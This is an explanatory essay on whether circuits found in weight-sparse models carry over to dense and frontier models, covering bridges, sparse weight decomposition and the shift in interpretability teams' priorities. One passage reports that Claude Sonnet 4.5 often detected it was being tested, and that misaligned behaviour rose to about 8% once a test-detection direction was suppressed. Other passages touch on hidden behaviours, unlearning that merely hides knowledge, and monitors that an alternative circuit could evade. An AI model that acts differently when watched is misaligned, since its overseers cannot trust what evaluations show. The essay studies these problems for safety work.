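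Closer comparisons of the circuits are less encouraging. The circuits in Sheng and Fu's dense and sparse models, which were trained on the same formal proofs, had little overlap when compared by groups of connections. The attack may therefore have carried over because both kinds of model average the signal, even if they use different connections to do it.

### What a bridge matches

Gao and colleagues' bridges link a sparse model to one particular dense model. They started with a trained four-layer dense model, then trained a four-layer sparse model together with one bridge before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back. The encoder keeps only the largest values, so a bridge resembles an SAE whose units are the sparse model's residual channels.

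The training loss adds these terms to the sparse model's usual loss for predicting text:

- the error in predicting each model's activations from the other's
- the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that runs the dense model up to some point and the sparse model from there on
- the same difference for a hybrid that runs the sparse model first and the dense model afterwards

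A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to assemble a full model from dense and sparse blocks. Gao and colleagues trained only on hybrids that switch between dense and sparse blocks once, which they describe as a first-order approximation to training on all of them.

To make the quote-type edit, the researchers measured how one sparse channel differed between single-quoted and double-quoted prompts. They used the bridge to convert that difference into a direction in the dense model, then added that direction at strengths from 0 to 1. The probability of the wrong closing quotation mark rose steeply as the strength increased.

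In another task, the model has to write a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". One sparse channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while" and should end in a colon. When Gao and colleagues transferred an edit of this channel, the dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker. They interpret the transferred change as a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

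The dense model doesn't change while the sparse model and bridges train, so its response to an edit is evidence about the dense model. The resemblance between the two models is much weaker evidence, because the loss rewards it. A sparse model trained alone might have learned a different method, whereas training with the bridges pushes the sparse model towards activations that they can translate.

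The loss also compares the models only between blocks. If a block in one model computes 2x as x + x and the matching block in the other computes it as 3x − x, the difference does not affect the loss. Even when a good bridge shows that the models pass similar information from block to block, the computations inside the blocks can therefore differ.

The string-closing circuit in the bridged sparse model resembles the one in the sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained without a bridge, which is some evidence that the sparse and dense models share a mechanism. If the dense model closed strings in a very different way, training the sparse model to match it should have produced a different circuit, though the bridges might have compensated for some of the difference.

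Modular addition would provide a useful control. Researchers could train a sparse network whose architecture favours the Clock algorithm and bridge it to a dense network that uses the Pizza algorithm. If the bridge losses were low and edits carried over even though the sparse network still used Clock, a successful bridge would be little evidence that two networks share an algorithm.

### Splitting the weights of a finished dense model

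Researchers can avoid the comparison between two models by describing a dense model's own weights in sparse terms. Yan and colleagues replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For an input h, they minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

while allowing A and B no more than K nonzero entries in total. An exact solution is impractical to compute, so the algorithm alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed. When they replace every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, the small errors accumulate, so they retrain the nonzero values on text and leave the zeros in place.

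The error is averaged over ordinary text, so the method uses its limited connections for inputs that are common there. Suppose one input channel has an average squared activation of 100 and another has 0.01. An error of 0.1 in a weight on the first channel adds 1 to the average squared error. Deleting a weight of 1 on the second adds only 0.01, so the method will delete that weight first. But if an unusual prompt drives the second channel to 10, the output will be wrong by 10. Researchers studying jailbreaks would therefore need to include similar text in the fitting data. Yan and colleagues also tested a version that uses no data and weights all input directions equally, but it can waste connections on directions the model rarely uses.

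They check faithfulness in two stages. They first compare the altered model's prediction loss with the original's, and they compare circuits from different methods only when the altered models' losses are within 0.001 of each other. They then rank the new units on training examples for a task and use held-out examples to test whether the top-ranked units are sufficient and necessary.

These tests apply to the altered model, so they don't show whether the original uses the same units. Still, this method has been tested nearer the size of current models than weight-sparse training has. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, and it needed less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives did. As a control, they factorised matrices exactly into dense parts, which showed that factorisation alone did not account for the smaller circuits.

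Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, instead splits a model's weights into simple components. It trains the components to add up to the original weights and reproduce the model's predictions, with only a few needed for any one input. A learned selector estimates which ones are needed. Bushnaq and colleagues used the method's 2026 successor for the circuit that continues "The princess lost".

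The method's main check of faithfulness is the random and adversarial ablation that showed the six-component circuit was incomplete. The method has been harder to apply to single matrices. When Yan and colleagues tested the original version, its loss was too far from the dense model's for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a variant trained to reconstruct the matrix's output.

Sparse Weight Decomposition and parameter decomposition can return different units for the same matrix. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input, can be written as the product of two identity matrices, with 4 nonzero weights in total, or as the product of a 45-degree rotation and its reverse, with 8. Sparse Weight Decomposition selects the first because it has fewer connections. Parameter decomposition depends on the inputs. If every input lies along one of the two diagonals, a pair of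 components along the diagonals needs only one active component per input, while a pair along the axes needs both, so parameter decomposition selects the diagonals. Both decompositions describe the matrix exactly, and the form of sparsity pressure determines which one is selected.

Another option is to make attention sparse after training, as in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. The fine-tuning penalises attention between tokens while trying to preserve the model's ability to predict text, but the original model may still rely on the connections it removes. One could check this by blocking those connections in the original model without retraining it. If its predictions got much worse, fine-tuning had changed how the model makes predictions as well as removing connections.

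### The limits of scale and what researchers study instead

Sparse training is unlikely to produce a frontier model, because it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense training. Better software could only narrow this gap. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose units, which handle scattered weights better. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, so it could never fit computing units as tightly as a chip built for dense models.

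Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Even in their existing models, circuits for more complex tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other work. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Gao and colleagues mainly propose using sparse models as model organisms, the biologists' term for simple species studied to learn about others. They would like to train a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a post introducing the paper, Gao describes a fully interpretable model of moderate size as the main goal, and suggests that it could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. This plan depends on some patterns of wiring recurring in sparse and dense models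 at every scale, though not every circuit has to carry over to frontier models. The only evidence they cite for this recurrence is the correlation between token losses, which they call preliminary.

They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take much less work than explaining everything the frontier model does, but narrow data makes it easier to match the frontier model's behaviour by a different method. A bridge trained on a few kinds of deception could rely on shortcuts that fail elsewhere, as many of the pruned pronoun circuits did.

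Other researchers study dense models directly. Shone and Dunlap use a model's own neurons, which require no extra training, and their findings don't have to transfer from another model. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most seemed to hide it instead. Researchers need the actual model to study these effects, because a sparse model trained separately would not have gone through the same fine-tuning.

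The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. They regret judging SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity for much of 2024. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE units would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

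Their leading example of useful work did not require finding a circuit. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model could often detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with detecting tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on model cognition. Lindsey explains that researchers need to monitor activations directly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey adds that researchers also need to investigate the causes of real incidents.

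These decisions were based more on judgements about time and usefulness than on evidence that sparse circuits fail to carry over. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed, and they don't think it should stop. One critic commented on their post that scientific breakthroughs rarely come from working backwards from a practical goal, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a fair argument for continuing to study sparse models, but someone deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a general theory.

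### Which claims carry over

Predictions about behaviour carry over best, because researchers can test them on the frontier model itself. They can use a sparse circuit to choose inputs that might make the frontier model fail, and a failure matters even if its cause differs from the one in the sparse model. To show that the cause is the same, researchers need control inputs that are just as unusual but that the circuit should handle correctly. For the bracket attack, these could be long flat lists, which a model that relies on averaging should still close with one bracket.

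Showing that a dense model represents a feature found in a sparse one is harder. A bridge trained to match the two models isn't enough evidence on its own. Researchers could also locate the feature in the dense model without using the sparse one, for example with a probe trained on labelled examples, and check whether editing it has a similar effect to the bridged edit. This would be fairly easy for quote type, because the correct labels are known.

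To show that two models follow the same steps, researchers need a test that would give different results for rival algorithms. In the sparse string-closing circuit, the last token attends to the opening quotation mark. A dense model could instead pass the quote type from each token to the next. If researchers blocked attention from the last token to the opening mark, the first method would fail and the second would still work. Zhong and colleagues could identify the Clock and Pizza algorithms because they had worked out what results to expect from each, but for most behaviours of a frontier model nobody has a list of candidate algorithms.

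Claims about particular neurons and connections carry over poorly. A dense model has no obvious counterpart to the nine connections in the string-closing circuit, so researchers have to choose new units. That choice affects the wiring they find. To support similar claims about a dense model, they would need to extract a circuit from that model, test it with adversarial ablation, and repeat the analysis with another way of dividing the weights.

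The riskiest inference from a circuit found in a sparse model is that a frontier model has no other way to produce the same behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and a larger model has room for more alternatives. If developers monitored only the circuit they knew from the sparse model, they could miss the same behaviour when another circuit produced it. They can disable the known circuit in the frontier model and check whether the behaviour persists on a wide range of inputs, but this can't rule out a circuit that only untested inputs activate.
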